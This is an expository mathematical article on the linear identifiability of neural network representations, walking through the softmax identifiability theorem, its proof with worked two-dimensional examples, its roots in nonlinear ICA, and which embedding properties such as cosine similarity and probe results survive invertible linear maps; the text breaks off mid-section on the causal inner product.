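# Linear identifiability of learned representations in classifiers, contrastive models and language models

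## What it means for a learned representation to be identifiable

A family of neural networks is linearly identifiable if any two networks in it that assign the same probabilities to the same outputs also compute the same internal representation of their inputs, up to an invertible linear map. This map is a fixed matrix, the same for every input, that turns one network's representation into the other's. Ordinary classifiers belong to such families, given enough variety in their outputs. So do autoregressive language models, which predict the next piece of text (a token) from the text before it, and contrastive models, which pick an input's true partner from among decoys. The theory grew out of independent component analysis, a branch of statistics, and reached mainstream deep learning between 2016 and 2020.

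The question of identifiability arises whenever someone trains a network twice. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so runs with different random seeds end with different weights. The two networks may still make nearly the same predictions, which leaves it unclear whether they have learned the same representation in different coordinate systems or different representations that happen to give the same answers.

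Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, trained two word-embedding models on the same large text corpus, giving each a two-dimensional representation that could be plotted directly. The two clouds of points differed, but a single linear map, fitted after training, brought one close to the other. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. After the best reordering of coordinates, the average distance between matching representations was 0.219 of the diameter of the representation space. The best rigid map (a rotation or reflection, with rescaling) reduced it to 0.150, and the best linear map to 0.131. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the linear maps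 include the rigid ones. The diameter is the largest distance between any two points in the space, so an average distance of 13 per cent of it still leaves room for real differences.

### A classifier with three labels

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks. Its layers turn a photograph x into a vector f(x), the embedding, which is whatever the network computes just before its last linear layer. For each label y the network also holds a vector g(y), the unembedding. The inner product f(x)ᵀg(y) is the label's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

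p(y|x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′))

Let d be the number of coordinates in each vector and k the number of labels. In this example k = 3, and we take d = 2, with g(cat) = (1, 0), g(dog) = (0, 1) and g(truck) = (0, 0). A photograph with embedding (2, 1) has logits 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for truck. A language model has the same last step on a larger scale. There, x is the text so far, y is the next token, and d is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2.

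Training lowers the average cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p(y|x), evaluated at the label that actually occurred. For the photograph above the loss is 0.41 if the label turns out to be cat and 2.41 if it turns out to be truck. Suppose the photograph is blurred, and that such pictures are cats 70 per cent of the time, dogs 20 per cent and trucks 10 per cent. Call this true distribution P. The expected loss splits into two parts:

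Σ_y P(y|x) · (−log p(y|x)) = −Σ_y P(y|x) log P(y|x) + Σ_y P(y|x) log [P(y|x) / p(y|x)]

The first part is the entropy of the labels, 0.802 here, which does not depend on the weights. The second, about 0.006, is the KL divergence from P to p, the average extra loss from predicting with p when P is true. Because the logarithm is concave, the negative of this divergence, Σ P log(p/P), is at most log Σ p = log 1 = 0, and it equals 0 only when p equals P. The divergence is therefore never negative, and the expected loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities match those of the data on every input in the data.

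If the family of models is well-specified, meaning that it contains the true distribution P, two networks that reach the minimum loss on unlimited data will both learn P. Their output distributions are then equal, as the identifiability theorems require. No real training run meets these conditions exactly.

Nelson and colleagues relax the first of these assumptions. The true distribution may lie outside the model family, as long as each input has a unique closest distribution, measured by KL divergence, that the network can reach. But they state this condition for fixed unembeddings, and a real network also learns its unembeddings, so ties become possible. Suppose three inputs each favour a different one of three labels, equally strongly, and the model has only one dimension. It can treat the three cases alike only by guessing evenly, which fits worse than treating them differently. Permuting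 the inputs and labels together then turns one best model into another with the same loss but different predictions. For models too narrow to express the true distribution, it is better to treat agreement between two minimisers as an assumption than as something the loss guarantees.

### When equal predictions pin down a model

In statistics, a family of distributions with parameters θ is identifiable if

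p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

The bias of a coin is identifiable because coins with different biases produce heads at different rates. If we write the bias as a product ab of two unknown numbers, a and b are not identifiable, because many pairs have the same product and more tosses cannot distinguish between them.

Neural network weights are also not identifiable, which Roeder and colleagues illustrate with two neurons in a hidden layer. Suppose the neurons output h₁ and h₂, and a neuron in the next layer receives w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. If we swap the two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, that neuron receives w₂h₂ + w₁h₁, which is the same number. The network therefore computes the same function with a different list of weights. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million such orderings, all of which give identical predictions.

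This failure does little harm, because the embedding of every input stays the same. It suggests comparing functions rather than weights. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two in its notation, using w for the network's weights and θ for the model's parameters in function space. We can then ask whether two models with equal output distributions must have f = f′ and g = g′.

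Classifiers with different embeddings can make the same predictions, as a second cat-dog-truck classifier shows. Let its embedding be f′(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x), f₂(x)), and let g′(cat) = (1, −1), with the other two unembeddings as before. The blurred photograph now has the embedding (3, 1), and its logits are still 2, 1 and 0. For every photograph, the new cat logit is f₁ + f₂ − f₂ = f₁, the same as the old one, and the other two logits are also unchanged, so the two classifiers always make the same predictions. The new embedding is the old one multiplied by an invertible matrix, and any other invertible matrix would also preserve the predictions, provided that the unembeddings change to compensate. Adding the same vector to all the unembeddings also preserves the predictions, because it shifts every logit of an input by the same amount and the softmax cancels the shift. Only the differences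 g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀), taken from some reference label y₀, affect the output.

Identifiability can instead be defined up to an equivalence relation, which is a weaker requirement than equality. Under such a relation, every model is equivalent to itself, equivalence holds in both directions, and two models equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other. The relation sorts models into classes, and a family is identifiable up to the relation if models with equal distributions always fall into the same class. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, credit the 2019 paper with bringing this notion to deep models. How much such a result tells us depends on the relation. The claim is trivially true if all models count as equivalent, and false under strict equality for the reasons just given.

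For models that score outputs by an inner product, the relation in question is linear equivalence. Two models are linearly equivalent when one invertible matrix A satisfies both

f(x) = A f′(x) for every x, and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y) for every y,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. In the example, A has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). A family is linearly identifiable if equal output distributions imply linear equivalence. The example establishes only the easy converse, that linearly equivalent models predict alike. That nothing worse than a linear map can separate two models with equal predictions is a theorem, and it requires the embeddings and the unembedding differences to span all d dimensions.

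*ICE-BeeM*, by Khemakhem and colleagues, defines weak identifiability, where a matrix and a constant shift relate two representations, and the stricter strong identifiability, where the coordinates match one by one after reordering, rescaling and shifting. The two classifiers above would count as the same only in the weak sense, because the first coordinate of one mixes both coordinates of the other.

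### Agreement between models and agreement with the truth

So far the comparison has been between two trained networks. A more ambitious question is whether a network's representation matches something in the world that produced the data, such as the pose of an animal or the light in a room. Researchers have often called a representation "identifiable" in either case, but Nelson and colleagues give the two notions separate names.

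A representation is statistically identifiable up to a group of transformations if, for any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, some member of the group maps one setting's representation onto the other's. The group might be the invertible linear maps, or only the rotations. Representations are then consistent between training runs that reach the minimum, up to a transformation in the group. Structural identifiability also assumes that unobserved variables u(x) underlie the data, and requires that some member of the group map each minimiser's representation onto u, so that the representations are correct up to such a transformation as well as consistent.

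Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because if two representations both map onto u, one can go from the first to u and then back from u to the second. The converse fails, as linear regression shows. If we use least squares to fit a straight line to data from a curved function, there is one best line under the usual conditions. Everyone who fits it to enough data gets the same slope, so the slope is statistically identifiable. But the fit cannot recover the curve, because no straight line equals it. Similarly, two classifiers could learn the same representation up to a linear map even if that representation corresponds to no physical cause of the photographs.

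Nelson and colleagues trace statistical identifiability to the textbook definition above, and structural identifiability to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated an observed distribution. Most theorems about classifiers and language models concern statistical identifiability, although they build on proofs that were meant to establish structural identifiability.

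### From independent components to classifiers

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the observed data are a mixture x = m(s) of independent sources s₁, …, sₙ, as when several microphones record several speakers. If the mixing function m is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, the sources can be recovered up to order and scale. If m can be any smooth invertible function, independence alone is not enough. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, recall a construction that takes any two variables x₁ and x₂ and builds a function of both that is independent of x₁, so independence cannot rule out any observed variable as a source. Deep generative models have a related problem, which Khemakhem and colleagues described in 2019. If the hidden variables follow a spherical Gaussian distribution, one can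 rotate them and have the first operation of the decoder undo the rotation. This changes the hidden values behind each data point but leaves the distribution of the data the same.

The way out was to use side information. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a time series into segments and trained an ordinary softmax classifier to tell from which segment τ a data point came. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones. For segments of equal length this means that

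f(x)ᵀg(τ) + b(τ) = log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x),

where b(τ) is a bias and p_τ is the density of the data in segment τ. Hyvärinen and Morioka then assumed that the sources are independent, that the mixing is smooth and invertible, and that the log-density of each source in segment τ is a fixed function q(sᵢ) multiplied by a coefficient λᵢ(τ), plus a constant. The right-hand side is then also a sum of products, each with one factor that depends on the source and one that depends on the segment. If the coefficients vary independently enough across segments, and the embedding has as many dimensions as the data, the two expressions can agree only if the values q(sᵢ) are an invertible linear function of the embedding, plus a constant vector. Linear ICA can then undo the linear map. What comes out is q(sᵢ), typically something like a square or an absolute value, and recovering the sources themselves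 takes a further argument that works only for some q. Hyvärinen and Morioka presented this as the first identifiability proof for a general nonlinear ICA model, although the 2018 paper gives that honour, with a "probably", to a more restrictive result of 2014 by Sprekeler and co-workers.

Hyvärinen and colleagues replaced the time segment with an observed auxiliary variable u, which could be a class label, the recent past of the series, or the sound that accompanies an image. They trained a network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u had been shuffled. For sources of the exponential form that Hyvärinen and Morioka had used, they again obtained recovery up to a linear map, provided u takes enough different values for a certain matrix of coefficient differences to be invertible. They still assumed that the sources are independent given u and that the mixing function is invertible.

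Two papers from 2020 studied identifiability without assuming hidden sources. One of them, *ICE-BeeM* (February 2020), models p(x|y), the probability of an input x given a label or other conditioning variable y, as proportional to exp(−f(x)ᵀg(y)). A classifier models the reverse, p(y|x). Khemakhem and colleagues show that f is unique up to a linear map and a shift, assuming that d + 1 values of y exist whose unembedding differences form an invertible matrix, and that f is differentiable with a Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives) of full rank. They introduce hidden variables only later in the paper, where they show that the same model can also recover sources, even sources that are not independent.

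Roeder and colleagues, whose paper followed in July, applied the same kind of reasoning to the ordinary softmax over outputs. Their paper dropped the explicit generative model used in the ICA papers and, with it, the invertible mixing function. The first theorem in *ICE-BeeM* already needed neither, but its condition on the Jacobian makes sense only for continuous inputs, which excludes text. Roeder and colleagues replaced that condition with one on the variety of outputs, which a table of token vectors can satisfy. Their theorem could therefore cover image classifiers, contrastive models, BERT and the GPT models then in use. Because the theorem makes no assumptions about the sources that generated the data, it relates one trained network to another but doesn't establish whether either has found those sources.

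## The linear identifiability theorem and its proof

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues applies to the softmax formula of the cat-dog-truck classifier, with the sum in the denominator taken over a set S of candidate answers:

p(y|x,S) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ_y′∈S exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′))

For the photographs, S is always {cat, dog, truck}. Including S in the formula lets it also cover contrastive models, whose decoys change from one training step to the next.

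### The models it covers

The table shows how four common kinds of model fit the formula. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains a network to identify which patch in a set comes later in an image. BERT is a language model that learns to restore tokens blanked out of a text.

| Model | Input x | Answer y | Embedding f(x) | Unembedding g(y) | Candidates S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | an image | its class label | output of the layer before the logits | the label's column in the last weight matrix | all the labels |
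| CPC | the patches so far | a later patch | a summary of the patches so far, times a matrix | an encoding of the later patch | the true patch and decoys from the same training batch |
| BERT | a text with blanks | the token missing from one blank | the network's output at that blank | the token's vector in a lookup table | the vocabulary |
| Autoregressive language model | the text so far | the next token | the network's output at the last position | the token's row in the last weight matrix | the vocabulary |

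CPC compresses the patches so far into a summary c, encodes each candidate patch as z, and scores the pair by zᵀWc, with a separate learned matrix W for each distance ahead. This score is the inner product of g(y) = z and f(x) = Wc, so the theorem applies to Wc. If W is invertible in both models, the summaries also agree up to a linear map, because Wc = AW′c′ gives c = W⁻¹AW′c′.

BERT predicts each blank separately, so when a text has several blanks, the product of its predictions only approximates their joint probability. The theorem uses only the formula for a single blank, which is exact.

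Many networks also add a bias b(y) to each logit. Appending a 1 to the embedding and b(y) to the unembedding makes the logit a single inner product in d + 1 dimensions. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) write the language model GPT-J this way in *All or None*. The appended coordinate is 1 in both models, so if the extended embeddings span all d + 1 dimensions, the matrix relating them must leave that coordinate unchanged. The matrix can still add multiples of that coordinate to the others, so the original embeddings are related by a linear map plus a constant shift.

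Roeder and colleagues also include the word-embedding model that they trained twice and plotted, a sentence encoder that learns to recognise neighbouring sentences, and the N-pair loss, a method for teaching a network which images belong together. They exclude word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, because it applies a further nonlinearity to the score and so doesn't fit the formula. The conclusion may still hold for word2vec, however. In its common negative-sampling version, the nonlinearity is the logistic function, which is invertible, so two such models that give equal probabilities to every pair of words also have equal scores, and the linear algebra of the proof applies to them as well.

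### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be two models with the same width d and the same candidates, and suppose they give each candidate the same probability on every input. Suppose also that (f, g) satisfies the diversity condition, meaning that its embeddings f(x) and its unembedding differences g₀(y) each span all d dimensions. The theorem is that the two models are then linearly equivalent, so f = Af′ and g₀ = A⁻ᵀg₀′ for a single invertible matrix A.

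To prove the first half, take an input x and two candidates a and b. The models agree on the probability of a and on the probability of b, so they agree on the ratio:

p(a|x,S) / p(b|x,S) = p′(a|x,S) / p′(b|x,S)

Within each model, the two probabilities have the same denominator, namely the sum over S. It cancels from the ratio and leaves

exp(f(x)ᵀg(a)) / exp(f(x)ᵀg(b)) = exp(f′(x)ᵀg′(a)) / exp(f′(x)ᵀg′(b))

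Taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))ᵀ f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀ f′(x)

This is a linear equation between the two embeddings of x. Its coefficients come from the unembeddings of a and b and do not depend on x. One such equation constrains the embeddings in a single direction, so we need d of them. Choose d pairs of candidates whose differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent, which the diversity condition makes possible, and write these differences as the columns of a d × d matrix G. Let G′ hold the differences for the same pairs in the other model. The d equations together are

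Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x)

and since G is invertible,

f(x) = Af′(x), with A = G⁻ᵀG′ᵀ.

The networks that compute f and f′ can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but their outputs are linearly related because they enter the logits only through inner products with fixed vectors. If no d differences are linearly independent, as in a classifier with d labels or fewer, G has no inverse, and the final step of the proof requires one.

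The same d pairs must work for every input, because otherwise A might change from one input to the next. Classifiers and language models meet this requirement because they always choose from the same candidates. The condition in Roeder and colleagues requires only that each input have d suitable pairs of its own, which is too weak when S varies. Suppose one network learns two unrelated tasks, and each task's inputs appear only with that task's candidates. We could multiply the embeddings by one matrix on the first task and by a different matrix on the second, then adjust each task's unembeddings to compensate, without changing any prediction. No single A would then link the new model to the old one. Contrastive models avoid this problem if they draw the decoys for all inputs from a common pool.

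### An example in two dimensions

Take d = 2 and three labels y₀, y₁ and y₂. Model 1 has the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), in that order, and model 2 has (0, 0), (½, −½) and (0, 1). Suppose that the models make the same predictions on every input. Let model 1 be (f′, g′) and model 2 be (f, g), and use the pairs (y₁, y₀) and (y₂, y₀). As y₀ has the zero vector in both models, the differences are just the unembeddings of y₁ and y₂, and the two equations are

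½f₁ − ½f₂ = f₁′
f₂ = f₂′

Solving for f₁ and f₂ gives f₁ = 2f₁′ + f₂′ and f₂ = f₂′, so A has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). We found A from the unembeddings alone. An input that model 1 represents as (1, 2) must therefore be at (4, 2) in model 2. We can check this by computing the logits, which are 0, 1 and 2 in model 1, and 0, 4 · ½ − 2 · ½ = 1, and 2 in model 2. Both models give the labels probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

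Comparing y₀ and y₂ with y₁ instead would give the same A from different equations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that A doesn't depend on which independent pairs we use. This is because A must send every f′(x) to f(x), and only one matrix can do that once the vectors f′(x) span the space.

### Why one diverse model is enough

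Roeder and colleagues assume that G and G′ are both invertible, which immediately makes A invertible. But this assumption is awkward when one of the two networks may not be available to inspect. Marconato and colleagues need the diversity condition for only one of the models, provided that both have width d.

Their argument uses the half of the condition that concerns embeddings. Since the vectors f(x) span all d dimensions, we can pick d inputs whose embeddings are independent and write them as the columns of an invertible matrix F. Let F′ contain the other model's embeddings of the same inputs. Applying f = Af′ to each column gives

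F = AF′

The rank of a product is at most the rank of either factor. F has rank d, so A and F′ both have rank d. A is therefore invertible, and the second model's embeddings also span the space. Its unembedding differences span the space too, because they are the image of the first model's under an invertible linear map, as the next part of the proof shows. So if diversity holds for one model, it also holds for any other model of the same width with the same predictions.

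In the example, suppose that all of model 2's embeddings lay on one line through the origin. With y₀ at the zero vector, the logits of y₁ and y₂ would then have the same ratio for every input. Model 1 can place one input at (1, 2) and another at (2, 1), which gives ratios of 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so the two models could not make the same predictions. If model 2 had a third dimension, it could match model 1 in two coordinates and have arbitrary embedding values in the third, as long as that coordinate was zero in every unembedding. Models of different widths therefore need a weaker notion of equivalence.

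The condition requires the embeddings themselves to span the space, not the differences between them. This matters for a model with output biases, where every extended embedding has 1 as a coordinate. The difference between any two such embeddings has 0 in that coordinate, so the differences can never span all d + 1 dimensions, although the embeddings can.

### The map between the unembeddings

For the second half of the theorem, return to the equation for a pair of labels and let b be the reference label y₀:

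f(x)ᵀg₀(y) = f′(x)ᵀg₀′(y)

We already know that f′(x) = A⁻¹f(x). Substituting this on the right gives

f(x)ᵀg₀(y) = f(x)ᵀA⁻ᵀg₀′(y)

This holds for every x, including the d inputs whose embeddings make up F. Stacking the d equations gives Fᵀg₀(y) = FᵀA⁻ᵀg₀′(y), and multiplying by the inverse of Fᵀ leaves g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀg₀′(y). In the example, A⁻ᵀ has rows (½, 0) and (−½, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (½, −½) and (0, 1) to itself, giving the unembeddings of model 2.

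Roeder and colleagues used a looser definition of linear equivalence. It required f = Af′ and g = Bg′ for some invertible matrices A and B, which could be unrelated. Models that predict alike satisfy such a relation once we take differences of unembeddings, but so do many models that predict differently. For example, if we double every embedding of model 1 and leave its unembeddings unchanged, then A is twice the identity and B is the identity. The logits of the example input become 0, 2 and 4, and the probability of y₂ rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The later papers require B = A⁻ᵀ. With this requirement, the relation holds exactly when two models predict alike, since f(x)ᵀg₀(y) = f′(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg₀′(y) = f′(x)ᵀg₀′(y), so Nielsen and colleagues state the theorem as an "if and only if".

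Using the raw unembeddings g instead of the differences g₀ also caused an error in the 2020 proof. Roeder and colleagues compared a label's probabilities on different inputs, where the denominators differ and so do not cancel. They therefore added the logarithm of the denominator to the embedding as an extra coordinate and matched it with a constant 1 in the unembedding. From d + 1 suitable inputs they obtained an invertible matrix between the extended unembeddings, then deleted its first row and column to get B. But the deleted column is multiplied by the constant 1, so the correct result is g = Bg′ plus a fixed vector, which they omitted. Model 1 is a counterexample to the published claim. Adding (1, 1) to all its unembeddings gives (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) and changes no prediction, yet no linear map sends (0, 0) to (1, 1). The error is easy to fix and does not affect the result for f.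 Marconato and colleagues state the result for the differences g₀, in which the vector cancels. Nielsen and colleagues also shift each model's unembeddings so that they sum to zero, after which g = A⁻ᵀg′ holds without any subtraction.

We can prove a much tighter result for models that use the same network on both sides than for classifiers, because the two maps are A and A⁻ᵀ rather than unrelated matrices A and B. The N-pair loss, for example, scores two images by f(x)ᵀf(y), so g = f. Differences between embeddings are then also differences between unembeddings, so they must transform by both A and A⁻ᵀ. Since these differences span the space, A = A⁻ᵀ, or equivalently AᵀA is the identity. If two such models make equal predictions, their embeddings can therefore differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

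### The version for energy-based models

The first theorem in *ICE-BeeM*, by Khemakhem and colleagues, has a similar proof for the reverse model, of inputs given labels:

p(x|y) = exp(−f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Z(y)

Here Z(y) is an integral over all possible inputs. Models of this kind are called energy-based, and f(x)ᵀg(y) is the energy, which is low where the data are dense. If we compare two labels y and y₀ at the same input, their denominators Z(y) and Z(y₀) differ and do not cancel. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

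g₀(y)ᵀf(x) = g₀′(y)ᵀf′(x) + b(y)

where b(y) collects the logarithms of the denominators in both models. As b(y) does not depend on x, stacking d of these equations and inverting leads to f(x) = Af′(x) + c, for a constant vector c.

So adding the same vector to every embedding leaves an energy-based model's distribution unchanged, which is not true of a classifier without biases. The energy-based model's denominator integrates over inputs, so any term that is the same for all inputs cancels. A classifier's denominator sums over labels, so its unembeddings can shift together instead.

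The last step is to show that A is invertible, for which Khemakhem and colleagues use derivatives. Differentiating f = Af′ + c with respect to the input gives J_f = AJ_f′, where J_f and J_f′ are the Jacobians of f and f′. The rank of A is therefore at least the rank of J_f, which they assume is the smaller of d and the number n of input coordinates. If d is at most n, then A is invertible. If d is greater than n, this argument shows only that A has rank at least n. For a five-dimensional input and a twenty-dimensional embedding, for example, A could have rank as low as five. To make A invertible in that case, the paper also assumes that there are d + 1 inputs whose embedding differences are linearly independent.

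This added assumption serves the same purpose as the spanning condition on f in Marconato and colleagues. It involves no derivatives, so it would make sense for text. An advantage of the Jacobian condition is that one can sometimes verify it from a network's design. Khemakhem and colleagues show that it holds almost everywhere for fully connected networks whose weight matrices have full rank, whose layers only narrow or only widen from input to output, and whose activation function is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and scales negative ones down. They also point out that their proof needs the condition at only one input. They could drop the condition if they put no requirement on the rank of A, but they concede that the resulting equivalence might be meaningless.

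### Which layers, which networks and which predictions

The theorem concerns only the last representation, the vector that enters the final inner product. In a language model, this is the output of the last layer after any normalisation that precedes the unembedding matrix. The proof doesn't cover earlier layers because later layers can undo changes to their outputs. Suppose a hidden layer outputs h and the rest of the network computes f(x) from it. A second network could output the cube of each coordinate of h and begin its next stage by taking cube roots. It would have the same f and the same predictions, but in general no linear map would relate the two hidden layers. Real architectures may not be able to do this exactly, so earlier layers of trained networks may still resemble each other. Accordingly, when Roeder and colleagues compared GPT-2 models, they described the last hidden layer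 as identifiable and the three earlier layers as not necessarily so.

Nielsen and colleagues note that the models may compute f with different architectures and any number of hidden layers, as long as they share the labels and the width d. The theorem can therefore apply to a recurrent network and a transformer as a pair. Language models with different vocabularies do not share their labels, but Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens they have in common. This is plausible because the first step of the proof uses only ratios of probabilities. If two models agree on the ratios among shared tokens, that step still works, since the other tokens affect only the denominators, which cancel.

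The premise about predictions is much harder to satisfy, because the two models must assign the same probability to every label on every input to which we want to apply the conclusion. Two models can agree on the most likely label for every input and have equal loss without their embeddings being linearly related. Suppose that d = 1 and that there are two labels and two equally frequent inputs, with the first label correct for both. One model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the first input and 0.6 on the second, and the other model does the reverse. Both models always rank the correct label first, and both have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.308. If we set the unembedding difference to 1 in each model, the embeddings are the log-odds of the correct label, which are 2.20 and 0.41 in one model and 0.41 and 2.20 in the other. A linear map in one dimension multiplies every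 embedding by the same number, and no single number takes 2.20 to 0.41 and also 0.41 to 2.20.

The argument from minimum loss to equal predictions requires a well-specified family, and Marconato and colleagues doubt that softmax models of natural language ever form one. A fixed width limits the distributions that a model can express, and there may be no finite width at which it could match the true distribution of text. The exponential function is also never zero, so a softmax model gives some probability to every continuation of every text, including continuations that never occur. The model can approach the true probability of those continuations, which is exactly zero, but can't reach it.

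## What agreement up to a linear map preserves and what it leaves open

Under linear equivalence, the embeddings of two models with the same predictions can differ by any invertible matrix A. A geometric property of one model's embeddings is therefore certain to hold for the other's only if every invertible matrix preserves it. The table applies this test to properties that researchers often infer from embeddings. It also shows which properties rotations and reflections preserve, because several ways of restricting A allow only those transformations.

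| Property | Survives any invertible matrix? | Survives rotations and reflections? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | yes | yes | the separating plane moves with the points |
| Predictions of the best unregularised linear probe | yes | yes | the probe's weights can absorb A |
| Parallel differences | yes | yes | if u = cv, then Au = cAv |
| Ratios of lengths along a line | yes | yes | A sends midpoints to midpoints |
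| Dimension of a span | yes | yes | independent vectors stay independent |
| Lengths | no | yes | A can stretch a vector |
| Angles and cosine similarity | no | yes | A can stretch one direction more than another |
| Nearest neighbours | no | yes | uneven stretching can reverse the order of two distances |
| Principal components | no | yes, turning with the data | stretching changes which direction has the most variance |
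| Single coordinates | no | no | each new coordinate can mix all the old ones |
| Sparsity | no | no | mixing fills in the zeros |

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) classify a longer list in this way. They conclude that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, is a family of claims, because the usual evidence for it includes both probe results, which are the same under any A, and cosines, which A can change.

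### Probes and differences

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's embeddings to find out what information they contain. Suppose a probe with weights w′ separates English from French texts in model 1. In model 2, the weights A⁻ᵀw′ give every text the same score, just as unembeddings transformed by A⁻ᵀ give the same logits. Every probe has such a counterpart, so the lowest achievable loss is the same in both models. This no longer holds if training also penalises the squared length of the weights, which is common. In the two-dimensional example, A has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The probe (1, 0) in model 1 has squared length 1, but its counterpart in model 2 is (½, −½), with squared length ½. The probe (0, 1) is its own counterpart. Reading the first coordinate of model 1 therefore incurs a smaller penalty in model 2 than in model 1, and probes trained with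 this penalty may disagree between the two models.

In many language models, the vector from the unembedding of "easy" to that of "easiest" is roughly parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". The log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is f(x)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)), so when two such differences are exactly parallel, the log-ratio for one pair is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for the other, whatever the text. Marconato and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, at least within the dimensions that affect the output, so any model with the same predictions must have the same parallel differences in those dimensions.

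A probe's weights transform by A⁻ᵀ, but a difference between two embeddings transforms by A. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, and researchers sometimes compare them by cosine or add a probe's weights to an embedding to steer the output. If both are (1, 0) in model 1, the weights can become (½, −½) and the difference (2, 0) in model 2, which lowers their cosine from 1 to 0.71. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into differences that works in every coordinate system is the one that sends every probe to zero.

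The inner product between the two vectors is still 1, though, and reading out features depends on this inner product. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers representations of the form Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ, where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the text and aⱼ is its vector. A probe bᵢ then returns Σⱼ zⱼbᵢᵀaⱼ. To measure feature i alone, bᵢ must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' vectors, but those vectors may be strongly correlated with one another. Every A preserves this near-orthogonality between probes and feature vectors. A can destroy orthogonality between the vectors of unrelated features, but linear readout doesn't require it.

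### The same predictions with different cosines

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Take two inputs that model 1 represents as (1, 2) and (2, −1). Their inner product is 2 − 2 = 0, so they are orthogonal. Model 2 represents them as (4, 2) and (3, −1), with a cosine of

(12 − 2) / (√20 · √10) = 0.71

In both models the logits are 0, 1 and 2 for one input and 0, 2 and −1 for the other. Someone who interprets cosine similarity as similarity of meaning would conclude that the inputs are unrelated in one model and fairly similar in the other, even though the two models always make the same predictions.

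Nearest neighbours can change too. Suppose another input is at (3, 3) in model 1 and (9, 3) in model 2. In model 1, it is 2.24 from the input at (1, 2), whose distance to the input at (2, −1) is 3.16. In model 2, the first distance grows to 5.10 and the second is still 3.16, so the nearest neighbour of the input at (1, 2) has changed.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in matrix factorisation for recommender systems, which assigns a vector to every user and item and predicts interactions from their inner products. If training penalises only the size of these products, we can stretch one coordinate of all the user vectors and shrink the same coordinate of all the item vectors by the same factor without changing the loss. With as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes all the item vectors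 orthogonal, so each item is similar only to itself. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three choices of rescaling gave identical predictions but very different similarities between items.

Penalising the user vectors and item vectors separately removes this freedom, apart from rotations, and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of meaning. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect the problem to be at least as bad in deep networks, because layers may be regularised differently.

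Transformers have a similar freedom inside their attention layers, which compare a "query" vector with "key" vectors by inner products. In the basic design, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the network's function. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards stored keys based on the cosine similarities among them. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff can therefore keep different tokens in two networks that compute the same function, though they don't question how well it works in practice.

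A trained network's cosines are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want evidence that the cosines are stable across random seeds before anyone attributes them to more than a single run. Training might well favour similar coordinates every time, which would explain why cosine similarity is often useful, but the identifiability theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### A metric from the unembeddings

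We can also replace the ordinary inner product with one that A doesn't change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a "causal inner product", under which two concepts are orthogonal whenever they are causally separable, meaning that we can vary either one without the other, as with the language of a word and the gender of the person it refers to. For two differences u and v between unembeddings, the paper chooses uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. The matching inner product for embeddings is f(x₁)ᵀΣf(x₂).

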